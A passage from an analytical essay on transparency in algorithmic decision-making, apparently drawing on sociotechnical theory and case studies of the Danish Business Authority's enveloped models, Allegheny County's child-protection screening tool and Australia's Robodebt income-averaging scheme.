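| Technology is reliable and supports the work | People can pause an automated process and take over |

The first heuristic, visibility, accounted for over 20% of the assignments, more than any other. That suggests people have trouble seeing what is going on at work even without AI. Sorting problems this way shows that the list covers the problems people run into, but not that an organisation that follows the list will have fewer of them.

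Herrmann's most useful claim is that technical features alone cannot provide transparency. If users don't understand an AI's output, they should be able to ask a data analyst, a developer or an expert in the subject. Unlike a fixed explanation, a colleague can hold the kind of conversation Miller describes and find out what the user wants to know.

But colleagues can only explain what they know, and nobody at the clinic could have told the gynaecologist how the secret overdose score worked. A colleague's explanation can also misrepresent the model, as any post hoc explanation can. Herrmann notes that trust in AI spreads between people, as when one person trusts a system because she trusts a colleague who trusts it. This helps if the colleague has good reason to trust the system, but otherwise it spreads over-reliance.

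Herrmann acknowledges that the tradition's methods focus on the wellbeing of people inside the system and pay too little attention to fairness towards people outside it. In the mines, the men who did the work also suffered when it went badly, but Dana does not work for the lender, and rotating its staff will not help her find out why it refused her. Herrmann wants visibility to extend to people like her, such as patients in health care, and suggests adding a heuristic that would make fairness part of the staff's own values and responsibility.

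### Extending the theory beyond one organisation

In *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, Xu and Gao (2024) think AI requires a larger change to the theory. Earlier designers typically arranged the social system around a technology that stayed the same. AI systems can learn, act with some autonomy and produce outputs nobody predicted, and they often connect several organisations. Xu and Gao therefore propose joint optimisation at four levels: the person working with an AI, the organisation, the network of connected organisations, and society.

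The third level is an improvement. In the German credit case, redesigning the work inside either the bank or the credit agency would not have closed the gap in responsibility between them.

Xu and Gao also propose nine design principles. One is transparency and explainability, which they define as making the system's outputs explainable so that users can understand how decisions are made. This is narrower than Herrmann's view because it leaves out what colleagues can supply. It seems too narrow in light of the mines, where the miners understood their machines but the managers did not know how much work the groups were making for one another.

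Another of Xu and Gao's principles is that people should keep ultimate authority over decisions. This is hard to accept as a general rule when an AI's judgments are much better than people's, as they were in Microsoft's simulated cases. Minimal specification seems wiser, since it would let a hospital decide for each task who has the final say. Xu and Gao say their principles still need to be validated.

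### Why the principles are hard to test

It is unclear what would count as evidence against sociotechnical design. Walker (2008), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, warns that people use "sociotechnical" so loosely that it could become a buzzword. Supporters can credit joint optimisation when a redesign succeeds and say the designers neglected either the people or the machines when it fails. Authors also tend to illustrate the principles instead of testing them. *Designing Socio Technical Systems*, for example, illustrates Clegg's list of principles with a customer service system. Forty years after the first coal studies, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989) had only 17 studies from which to estimate the average effect of sociotechnical changes, and still described that effect as very uncertain.

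The approach has also had a discouraging record in practice. Mumford says few companies that tried it had any long-term success, because bureaucracy seemed safer. Trist blames managers who did not want to share power. He recalls that the National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results but had other priorities. Even if these explanations are correct, the approach often fails to survive in ordinary organisations, which is a serious weakness in a theory about how to organise work.

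A defender can reply that the separate principles are easier to test than the theory as a whole. A hospital group could introduce the same diagnostic model on 20 wards, keeping pay and staffing the same on all 20. Doctors on ten wards chosen at random would see an explanation with each diagnosis. Doctors on the other ten would see only the diagnosis, but would have a few minutes set aside to check the findings it depends on and the authority to correct the patient's record. If the second group caught no more of the model's errors than the first, that would count against the principle of controlling problems at their source. The Durham researchers came close to this design with their two composite longwalls, though they had only one of each kind and did not assign the men at random.

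## The Danish Business Authority's unexplainable models

The Danish Business Authority (DBA) is a government agency of about 700 people that runs Denmark's register of companies. The register holds some 809,000 companies, which file about 292,000 annual statements a year. Staff check registrations and statements for mistakes and fraud. They can refuse a new company its business number, and the agency can forcibly dissolve an existing one. The DBA set up a Machine Learning Lab in 2017, partly because the volume of documents was growing fast.

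Nobody could fully explain some of the lab's best models, which is a problem for a public body that has to defend its decisions in court. The agency's chief consultant said it was very important to her that a system not be a black box, but a data scientist at the lab said they would use a black box if it performed better, then work out how to explain it. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) describe how the agency dealt with this in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*. They interviewed 14 people between August 2018 and October 2020, and one of the researchers kept field diaries while working at the agency from September 2017.

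They studied eight projects:

| Project | What the model produces | Method | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Probability that a founding document is signed | Neural network | Look at the page |
| ID Verification | Text from an identity document | PassportEye, a ready-made program | Compare it with the picture |
| Sector Code | Probabilities for a company's industry code | Neural network | Read the company's description of its work |
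| Auditor's Statement | Probability of violations in how a company values its assets | Random forest | Read the statement |
| Land and Buildings | Probability that a company breaks accounting policies on property | Random forest | Read the statement |
| Company Registration | Probability that a new company is fraudulent | Boosted trees | Investigate the company |
| Bankruptcy | Probability that a company will fail | Boosted trees | Wait |
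| Recommendation | Suggested content for users of the agency's website | Undecided at the time | Ask the users |

The last column is an inference from what each model does, and it turns out to matter more than the method.

### Limiting what a model can do

The agency limited what each model could do, so staff could use it safely without understanding how it worked. Asatiani and colleagues call this envelopment, although the agency had not taken the idea from the academic literature. The term comes from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space its arm can reach. Factories mark that space on the floor and keep people out of it.

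Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, applies the idea to AI, borrowing an example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A dishwasher works well because it is a closed box built around a simple machine. A humanoid robot washing up in a kitchen would keep encountering situations its designers had not foreseen, and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate and scrub it.

Robbins thinks people focus too much on how algorithms can explain themselves and should ask more often which decisions an unexplained algorithm may make. He would let an opaque model classify moles as malignant or harmless but not refuse loans, because a refusal can harm the applicant, who deserves reasons. Harm cannot be the whole difference, however, because a missed cancer is worse than a refused loan. A better distinction is whether the model's answer can be checked. A biopsy can confirm or correct the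 classification of a mole, but a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Most of the DBA's projects are like the mole case, because a person can check the model's answer against a document.

### Five kinds of limit

Robbins argues that we need to know five things about a model before we can envelop it. Asatiani and colleagues turned these into five kinds of limit and looked for each at the agency.

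A boundary limits the inputs a model receives. When an outside evaluator gave the Signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model classified it as a signed document. It had been trained only on black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The lab added a filter that removes other kinds of images before they reach the model. The agency also preferred many small, loosely connected systems to a single large one, so that a failure in one system would be less likely to spread.

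The agency limits training data to control what its models learn from. It does not let them learn continuously from incoming cases. Staff train a model, accept that it will not improve with use, and retrain it when necessary. This prevents the model from changing unnoticed, but the model can also become outdated. A case worker on Company Registration recalled a wave of fraud among bakeries some years earlier. Looking for bakeries no longer made sense because the fraud had moved to businesses such as flower shops. Robbins also stresses the need to know the training data because developers trained skin cancer models mostly on fair-skinned patients, and a clinic that knows this can test such a model before using it on other patients.

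Input limits keep out data the model handles badly. In the ID Verification project, people submitted photographs taken in any light and against any background, and PassportEye's results were very poor. Staff found that it was sensitive to the image's angle and began rotating the pictures to get more reliable readings. Rotating the pictures corrected the inputs more than it restricted them, so the example fits Robbins's category only loosely.

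Output limits restrict what can follow from a model's result. The Auditor's Statement model produces a probability, and a case worker decides what to do about it. Robbins's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and can do nothing worse than make a bad move, whatever position it faces.

A function limit restricts the purposes a model may serve. Asatiani and colleagues found no discussion of such limits at the agency, probably because regulations had already fixed what each system was for. The closest they found was a concern about data on people's incomes, which are secret in Denmark. The lab's chief data scientist said that a model using such data needed extra controls to keep the agency within its original intentions.

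The Bankruptcy project shows why a function limit might be needed. The model's bankruptcy probabilities help Early Warning Europe, a network that supports struggling companies, reach those companies in time. A bank could use the same probability to call in a loan, which might cause the predicted bankruptcy. Consultants outside the agency use the model, and the agency is not responsible for what they do with it, which leaves a gap in an arrangement meant to ensure accountability for opaque models.

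### From prototype to use

The Signature project shows who was responsible for what. The law requires a signature on the document that establishes a company. The lab built a prototype with help from case workers, who handle registrations and had proposed most of the agency's AI projects. Under the agency's procedure, a steering committee then decides whether to put a model into use, based on the prototype and documents such as an evaluation plan. Outside consultants install the model and maintain the software.

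Since the model returns probabilities, someone has to decide how high the probability of a missing signature must be before a person looks at the document. For some models, the lab suggests a threshold and case workers are free to move it. Suppose that 1,000 documents arrive, 60 of them unsigned, and case workers are choosing between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Documents flagged | Unsigned documents caught | Unsigned documents missed |
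|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 120 | 58 | 2 |

The lower threshold catches eight more unsigned documents but gives the case workers 55 more documents to check. They know how long a check takes and how much trouble an unsigned document causes later, so they are better placed than a data scientist to choose the threshold. They don't need to understand the neural network to choose, but they need to know how many unsigned documents it misses, which they can learn only by checking some of the documents it passed.

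Case workers can overrule a model's output or "mute" the model altogether. They muted one model whose output they found useless, and the lab took it down and retrained it. The lab's team leader thought this power had done a lot to make staff accept the technology. Case workers are also responsible for evaluating the models and for retraining them with the data scientists. One case worker, who described himself as not very technical, said that training a model and seeing its output had helped him understand it.

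When a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker is accountable for the decision. He can say that he looked and found no signature. He does not have to say, in one data scientist's words, that "the neural network said it because of a variable 644 in the corner". His answer fully justifies the decision. The company's owner can check it against her own copy and fix the problem by signing. Knowing how the network detected the missing signature would not help her.

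If the case went to court, the agency would present the case worker's decision. The team leader believed this was all the law required as long as a person was involved, but he wanted to be able to explain the model's part too. His caution is prudent, because under the SCHUFA ruling a score about a person can itself count as the decision if staff draw strongly on it.

The arrangement works for signatures because checking one takes seconds, but reading an annual statement closely takes much longer. If a case worker spent four hours on each of the 292,000 statements and worked 1,600 hours a year, the agency would need 730 people for this job alone, more than its whole staff. When checks are slow, a model mainly affects which companies get checked at all.

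### Tasks that need less explanation

Wulff and Finnestrand (2023), in *Creating meaningful work in the age of AI*, argue that organisations should minimise the need for explainable AI by arranging tasks according to sociotechnical principles. They reason that an opaque model makes its users want explanations, but meeting that demand can make the model less accurate and therefore seem less useful. The organisation then loses interest in redesigning work to benefit from it.

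Explainability lowers accuracy when designers switch to a simpler model to achieve it, but post hoc explanations leave the predictions unchanged. The recommendation can still be defended without this trade-off, because post hoc explanations have rarely helped people catch errors. An explanation matters less when a task is arranged so that a person can check the answer directly, as with signatures.

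Wulff and Finnestrand also divide the goals of explainability into pattern goals and experience goals, and use this division to design both the tasks and the process of developing the AI. The names suggest that pattern goals concern the patterns a model has found, and experience goals concern what the model is like to work with. On that reading, the distinction fits a disagreement at the DBA. The company registration team wanted a model that would point to suspicious areas they had never thought of. Other control departments wanted to show the model a case with eight known faults and get back similar cases.

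A department that already knows the pattern mostly needs a reliable model. The registration team, however, needs to know what the model has detected, because otherwise its staff will not know what to investigate. Reorganizing their work cannot remove this need, because their job is to learn about new kinds of fraud.

### Why this company?

A case worker who finds fraud can justify the penalty with the evidence. That does not tell the owner why the agency investigated her company and not another. Suppose 1,000 restaurants and 1,000 consultancies register, and 50 of each are fraudulent. A model sends these companies to the investigators:

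| | Investigated | Fraudulent and caught | Honest but investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| Consultancies | 50 | 5 | 45 |

All 35 penalties are justified, yet a fraudulent restaurant is six times as likely to be caught as a fraudulent consultancy. The agency also investigated the owners of 170 honest restaurants, and it found no wrongdoing that could justify those investigations. If the model had picked out restaurants because immigrants own many of them, nobody could tell from any single case file.

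An agency could discover this pattern without explaining the model by investigating some companies at random and comparing how much fraud it found in each trade with how often the model sent companies in that trade to investigators. This supports the view that organisation can substitute for explanation when the aim is to find errors. It helps the honest restaurant owner less, because she would still not know why she was investigated.

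The agency treats companies better when it tells them about problems before it makes a decision, because the owner can still fix them and then has nothing to appeal. It has around 160 rules for checking company reports. Some rules block a report until the company corrects an error, such as assets and liabilities that do not match. Others only produce a warning that most people report differently, which the company can ignore.

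Altmeyer, Dobbe and Liem study a higher-stakes case, a black-box model that officials in a major Dutch city once used to help detect welfare fraud. They treat explainability as a property of the whole decision-making system, including the institutions around the model, which differs from saying that those institutions make explanation unnecessary. On their view, a city has not yet made its decisions explainable if it can describe its model's limits but cannot tell a claimant why it investigated her. Courts can take a similar view. Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2025) note in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* that Dutch courts found a government AI system unlawful because it was too opaque to give people meaningful explanations.

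### The person at the end of the process

Asatiani and colleagues describe a human as the final boundary around every model that deals with the agency's customers, because a case worker always verifies the model's suggestions. The protection this gives depends on how well the case worker checks them.

Robbins overlooks this when he discusses a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He argues that if the program misses a case, the caller is no worse off than if the program had not existed. That is true only if the operator ignores the lack of an alert. An operator who would have suspected cardiac arrest might be reassured when the program detects nothing, and the experiments on reliance give good reason to expect this.

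A model's prediction is unlikely to convince a case worker that an unsigned page is signed, but a high probability of fraud could much more easily sway one who is deciding whether an odd set of accounts is fraudulent. Asatiani and colleagues did not measure how often the models were wrong or how often either kind of check caught a mistake. Their evidence that envelopment succeeded is that the agency put several models into use and its staff thought the arrangement worked.

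Those staff had reasons to think well of it. Most interviewees had built or worked with the models, and none represented a company the agency had judged. The agency also paid half the cost of one author's doctorate, which gave the researchers unusually good access but also tied them to the organisation they were assessing. The researchers acknowledge that they could not study long-term effects, and that private firms with other priorities might do things differently.

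The DBA's managers were also unusually willing to try small projects that might fail quickly, and the agency employed its own data scientists. An organisation that bought a finished system from a supplier might have no one to retrain a muted model, and its managers might not let staff mute one. Aalto University's *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety* presents envelopment as a way for organisations in general to expand their use of advanced AI safely, but one agency's experience is not enough to show that.

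Asatiani and colleagues are more cautious, advising organisations to try hard to find an interpretable model before accepting a black box. They cite Rudin's argument that an accurate interpretable model often exists, and they regard such a model as better than an enveloped black box.

### Later research

Rinta-Kahila, who worked on the Danish study, later conducted three new case studies of AI projects with other colleagues. They describe three gaps that can spoil such a project: users may misunderstand the model, the model may misrepresent the world, and users may be wrong about the world. They treat explanation as a way to close these gaps. Over several rounds of development, data scientists explain the model and subject experts explain their work.

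This makes explanation seem harder to replace than it did in the Danish study. People have to learn how a model fails before they can set limits on it. The DBA learned about the toy animal because someone happened to try one. Some understanding of what the network responds to might have helped the lab find that weakness sooner. But the new study also focuses on data scientists and expert users and leaves out the people the models affect.

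*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) derives ten patterns for managing AI from a set of case studies. It concludes that no single pattern is best and that organisations have to keep evaluating and revising whichever they choose. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* applies sociotechnical theory to finding patients for medical trials. It argues that how closely staff supervise a model, and how much the model needs to explain, are choices to make while designing the work. A model that finds more suitable patients could still make recruitment worse if staff have trouble verifying its suggestions. Neither work tests whether an enveloped black box causes less harm than an explained one.

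### Models that can do almost anything

Robbins accepted that his approach would rule out general AI, because nobody could specify the inputs, outputs and functions of a machine meant for every task. He did not think this mattered much, and compared debating the ethics of general AI to debating the ethics of eating unicorn meat. The problem is now a practical one because language models do so many kinds of work.

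*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) lists some of what AI agents produce at work, including plans, drafts, computer code, summaries and labels for legal risk. One agent's plan can become the list of tasks that others carry out, and a note in an agent's memory can become what the whole system treats as true. Agents also coordinate before any person sees the result, so a case worker at the end of the chain might check only the last step. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves to future research the question of which decisions such systems can make within "preauthorized envelopes", which need a person's approval, and which they should not make at all because the evidence is too weak.

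If the DBA replaced its Auditor's Statement model with a general language model, it would lose control of most of the training data, which the developer would have chosen. It would also have less control over the input, since an auditor could word a statement to influence the model. The agency could still restrict the output to one of three codes and a quotation from the statement, and a simple program could check that the quotation appears in the statement. A case worker could read the quotation and decide whether it broke the rules. But if the agency also let the model write to the company, the output could be almost anything, and someone would have to check every letter.

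## Child protection screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help call screeners at its child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. An investigation can be traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong, but without one a child may remain in danger. Screeners can't check the model's answer by looking at a document, as staff at the Danish Business Authority usually could, because it predicts what will happen to a child over the next two years.

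### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges abuse as defined by the state. Other reports mostly allege neglect, and the county can investigate or dismiss them. These made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). For each one, a screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

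The tool draws on the same records, which cover everyone named in the report. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the county's data warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people. They include earlier hotline reports, court and jail records, and records of mental health and drug treatment. The tool does not use race, and it stopped using welfare benefit records in November 2018.

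The first version contained two models. One predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The current version predicts only removal, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) treats as a sign of very serious safety problems. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Removal and harm are not quite the same, because children can suffer harm that no court hears about, and removal depends on the judgement of investigators and judges.

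The tool converts each child's predicted risk into a score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). If a report involves several children, the screener sees only the highest score, and sometimes not even that:

| Result | What the screener sees | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", without a number | The county investigates unless a supervisor approves dismissing the report |
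| Score below 11 and no child under 12 | "Low Risk Protocol", without a number | The tool recommends dismissal, but staff can investigate without special approval |
| Anything else | The number | No default |

The ages and cut-offs have changed over time. Supervisors who override the high-risk default must also give written reasons.

Screeners receive no explanation of the score, though the model is not especially hard to explain. Since late 2018 it has used LASSO, a method that gives each characteristic a weight and sets many of the weights to zero. The county deliberately tells screeners little about the model because it fears they would adjust what they enter to get the score they want. But it publishes detailed documentation, so an outside researcher can know more about the model than the screeners who use it.

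The county does not show investigators the score because it does not want to bias them, so they cannot tell parents what it was. The department's web page covers the tool's purpose, development and evaluations but does not mention telling families their scores. The page still describes the tool as in use, and a 2026 article by Rittenhouse and colleagues treats version 3, from July 2019, as the latest.

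### When the scores were wrong

During the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault gave screeners some incorrect scores. Database queries wrongly returned zero for certain inputs, so a family with a long history might appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports that staff were free to investigate or dismiss. Most of the scores were correct or nearly correct, but enough were wrong to test whether staff followed incorrect scores.

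If staff had simply followed the tool, two families with a displayed score of 13 would have been equally likely to face an investigation, even if one of the scores should have been 19. They were not:

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, other reports | About 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory to investigate, all | 66% |
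| Displayed as mandatory, but should not have been | 57% |

The investigators had not seen the scores, and their decisions supported the screeners' judgement. Of the reports they investigated with displayed scores of 11–15, they opened a case for services in more than half of those with an underestimated score and in 15% of the others.

Staff did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. For reports whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations that led to neither a new case nor a link to an existing one fell from 63% to 56%, which suggests that the county was investigating fewer families unnecessarily.

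Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, perhaps because dismissing those reports required a supervisor's approval.

When the correct score was high enough to make investigation mandatory, staff were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues infer that screeners had recognised the risk from other information. But if the displayed score didn't affect whether these families were investigated, it is unclear why the tool's introduction raised their investigation rate. Its introduction may have prompted screeners to read the records more carefully, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

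### Racial disparity

About 13% of the county's population is Black, but half of the reports involve a Black child. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked whether staff reduced or increased this imbalance when they disagreed with the tool. They compared actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under that policy, compared with 9 points in the actual decisions.

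The county then sent them better data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022):

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
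| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

They had chosen 15 as the cut-off partly because it would produce about as many investigations as staff actually made. In the new data, it would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated 47%. But the finding does not depend on this. If the county had investigated only the children with mandatory scores, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points.

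The new data did reverse the earlier finding that the tool alone seemed more accurate than staff. Staff were now slightly more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is better. The accuracy measure is also poor, because it counts an investigation as correct if the child was later removed or soon reported again, and the decision to investigate can affect both outcomes.

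Seven of the 13 staff whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed said they did not base their decisions on a family's race. Many believed that the tool scored families with a long history of using public services too high, and they corrected for that. One family that had used public mental health services more than 50 times scored 20. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve nothing. Since Black families have more contact with public services on average, corrections like this narrow the racial gap, though only some staff intended that effect. Some screeners also considered whether racial bias had influenced the person making the report. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because children in one group may be in greater danger or need more help.

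### The case for the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They think the proper comparison is with staff decisions from before the tool was introduced. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, so they are not neutral, but their objection is reasonable.

They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk reports. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. They got a similar result for removals when they used abuse reports, which the county always investigates, to account for other changes over time. This is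 larger than the 0.7-point improvement in the table above, but they counted reports instead of children, covered more years and adjusted for differences between reports.

The two findings are compatible. The tool seems to have made staff more consistent, while staff kept it from increasing the disparity as much as it would have alone.

The developers' best argument may be that before 2016, screeners had access to hundreds of pieces of information about each family but little guidance on how to use them, and the county could not tell whether anyone had looked. A score at least ensures that the records play some part. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at another agency, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced hospital stays for child injuries. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the pattern of its results suggests that the score freed workers to concentrate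 on the allegations.

The county also deserves credit for its openness with researchers, without which we would know far less about the tool's weaknesses. It commissioned independent evaluations and an ethical review, disclosed the fault, and let outsiders watch its staff at work.

### The screeners' own theories

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Most of them knew very little about how the tool worked, although it had been in use for about five years. One screener asked the researchers to explain it, and another compared relying on it to religious faith.

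So they investigated it themselves. Screeners bet on what a family's score would be. They discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Their theories were partly right:

| What staff believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children raise the score | Correct |
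| Receiving welfare benefits raises the score | The model no longer used benefit records |
| More people on the report raise the score | True for parents and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children had a negative weight |
| The current allegation hardly matters (some staff) | The model had included its general type since 2018 |

The fourth belief may be more accurate than it looks. Screeners see the highest score of any child on the report, so adding a child can raise the displayed score even if having more children on the report slightly lowers each child's score. A list of weights would not have made this obvious.

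The county feared that staff would try to influence the score, and keeping its workings secret did not entirely prevent this. One worker thought the type of allegation affected the score, and avoided selecting too many types when that seemed likely to raise it unfairly. Staff will try to influence a score they consider wrong, and if they have to guess how it works, they may also influence it by mistake.

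Knowing about the families helped staff more than knowing about the model. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, it was low because the tool had no information about a visiting relative who might be dangerous. Staff also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each call adds to the family's history and can raise the score even if the child is in no more danger than before.

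### Freedom to disagree

Staff also wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool estimated the risk of removal over two years. A score and a supervisor's judgment can therefore differ and both be right. For example, a 15-year-old who skips school might have a high score because of years of contact with public services, even though a supervisor saw no danger in the truancy itself.

Supervisors had the authority to act on such disagreements. They dismissed about a third of the reports displayed as mandatory in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, while Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21% of children. But an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the tool. Although nobody knew of a fixed limit on overrides, some staff believed there was an unspoken one and said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement.

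Writing the reasons for an override took time, and staff doubted that it did any good. When they reported possible errors, they tended to be told why the score was right, and some gave up. Supervisors who ordered investigations because of the score also had trouble justifying them to the caseworkers assigned to carry them out, since caseworkers never saw the score.

The laboratory experiments on over-reliance mostly don't reproduce this kind of pressure, because their participants had no manager counting how often they disagreed with the tool. A screener who follows a bad score to avoid trouble may not trust the tool at all, and a better explanation of the score would not relieve the pressure on her to agree.

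Caseworkers in Douglas County, where the developers of the Allegheny tool had built another, have felt freer to disagree with the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of their discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. Like the Allegheny staff, they thought the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context.

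### Whether transparency made the difference

Allegheny's screeners corrected many wrong scores without being given explanations for them. They could do this because they had heard the call, could read the family's records and could reject the tool's recommendation with a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it. Nobody has tested whether those four would catch a similar fault.

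Access to the records is a kind of transparency about the family rather than the model. The woman whose overdose score rose because of her dogs' prescriptions needed the same kind of transparency. Such access helps most when the error is in the data, as it was in Allegheny. The fault there was a fairly easy test in this respect because screeners could see the correct history on their screens.

None of these studies compared screeners who received explanations with screeners who did not, so they cannot show that explanations would have been useless. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped screeners notice the fault, or could instead have led them to trust the summary and stop reading the records. If the tool had displayed "earlier reports: 0" for a family with six, someone would probably have noticed the fault much sooner. An explanation seems more likely to help if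 the display shows the values beside links to the original records, but that needs testing.

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful way to think about what else was missing. It borrows the term "sociotechnical gap" from Ackerman, who used it for the difference between what people need from a system socially and what the technology can support. In explainable AI, this is the gap between what an explanation offers and what a workplace needs.

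Their clearest example is a company whose AI recommended prices for large technology sales. The system was 90% accurate and displayed its confidence and the three factors that mattered most, but only 10% of the sales staff used it. Junior staff were afraid to contradict it, and senior staff thought they knew better. The staff wanted to see how colleagues had responded to its recommendations and why. Use rose to 42% when the company started a shared spreadsheet for this, and to 87% when it built the information into the software. These figures do not show that the prices improved.

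One Allegheny screener asked for the top three things influencing the score. The sales staff had such a list and mostly ignored it. It would probably be more useful in Allegheny, where a screener who learned that a father's record had raised the score could check whether he still saw the child. But the list would not tell her how supervisors had handled similar reports, or whether her last override had been a mistake. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners did not learn what happened to families after they made a recommendation, which left them little chance to improve. The county could partly fix this by telling screeners what happened, and by responding to their comments on the tool as possible evidence of a fault.

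Staff knowledge is limited too. One screener said she might not know that a father had last seen his 15-year-old son when the boy was three. The boy's mother would know, but she can only correct the mistake if someone tells her that the father's record is counting against her family.

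## Robodebt and the unexplained debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people that it had overpaid their welfare benefits and wanted the money back. Some of them owed something, but many of the debts were wrong. Like the mother in Allegheny County, these people knew facts that could have corrected the mistake. But the government didn't tell them how it had calculated the debt, so they didn't know which facts mattered.

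The scheme became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal" in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

### How averaging created debts

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients had to declare their earnings to the Department of Human Services. The tax office instead held the total each employer had paid a person over a period, which the employer could give as the whole financial year.

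The department's system compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient didn't explain why, it applied this rule:

Assumed income per fortnight = total pay the employer reported / number of fortnights in the period

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year. Dividing by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. To calculate the resulting debt, we assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

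| Each fortnight | First 13 | Last 13 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| What averaging assigned to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit the system thought she was due | n/a | A$50 |

The system would calculate that the department had overpaid her by A$450 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. It could then add a 10% penalty, although nobody had shown that she failed to report anything. She would owe A$6,435 despite having declared her income correctly all year.

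Averaging gives the right answer if someone earned the same amount every fortnight and the employer reported the exact period they worked. If this employer had given the dates of the job, dividing A$26,000 by 13 fortnights would have produced A$2,000 per fortnight and no debt.

Robodebt used a simple rule, not machine learning. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes lawyer Raymond Sun describing it as "not technically an AI system". In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) considers even the term automated decision-making a stretch, since the department had mostly removed the human investigation from an existing process.

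The rule is easier to understand than any of the interpretable models doctors have used. The department could have explained the woman's debt in one sentence, and she would have seen the mistake at once: "We divided your year's pay by 26 and assumed you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when you told us you earned nothing."

### Where the information stopped

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but staff used to investigate the differences, reviewing about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, get detailed pay records from the employer. After September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and it intended most cases to involve no staff. There was often nobody to notice a wrong result and reject it, as Allegheny's screeners could.

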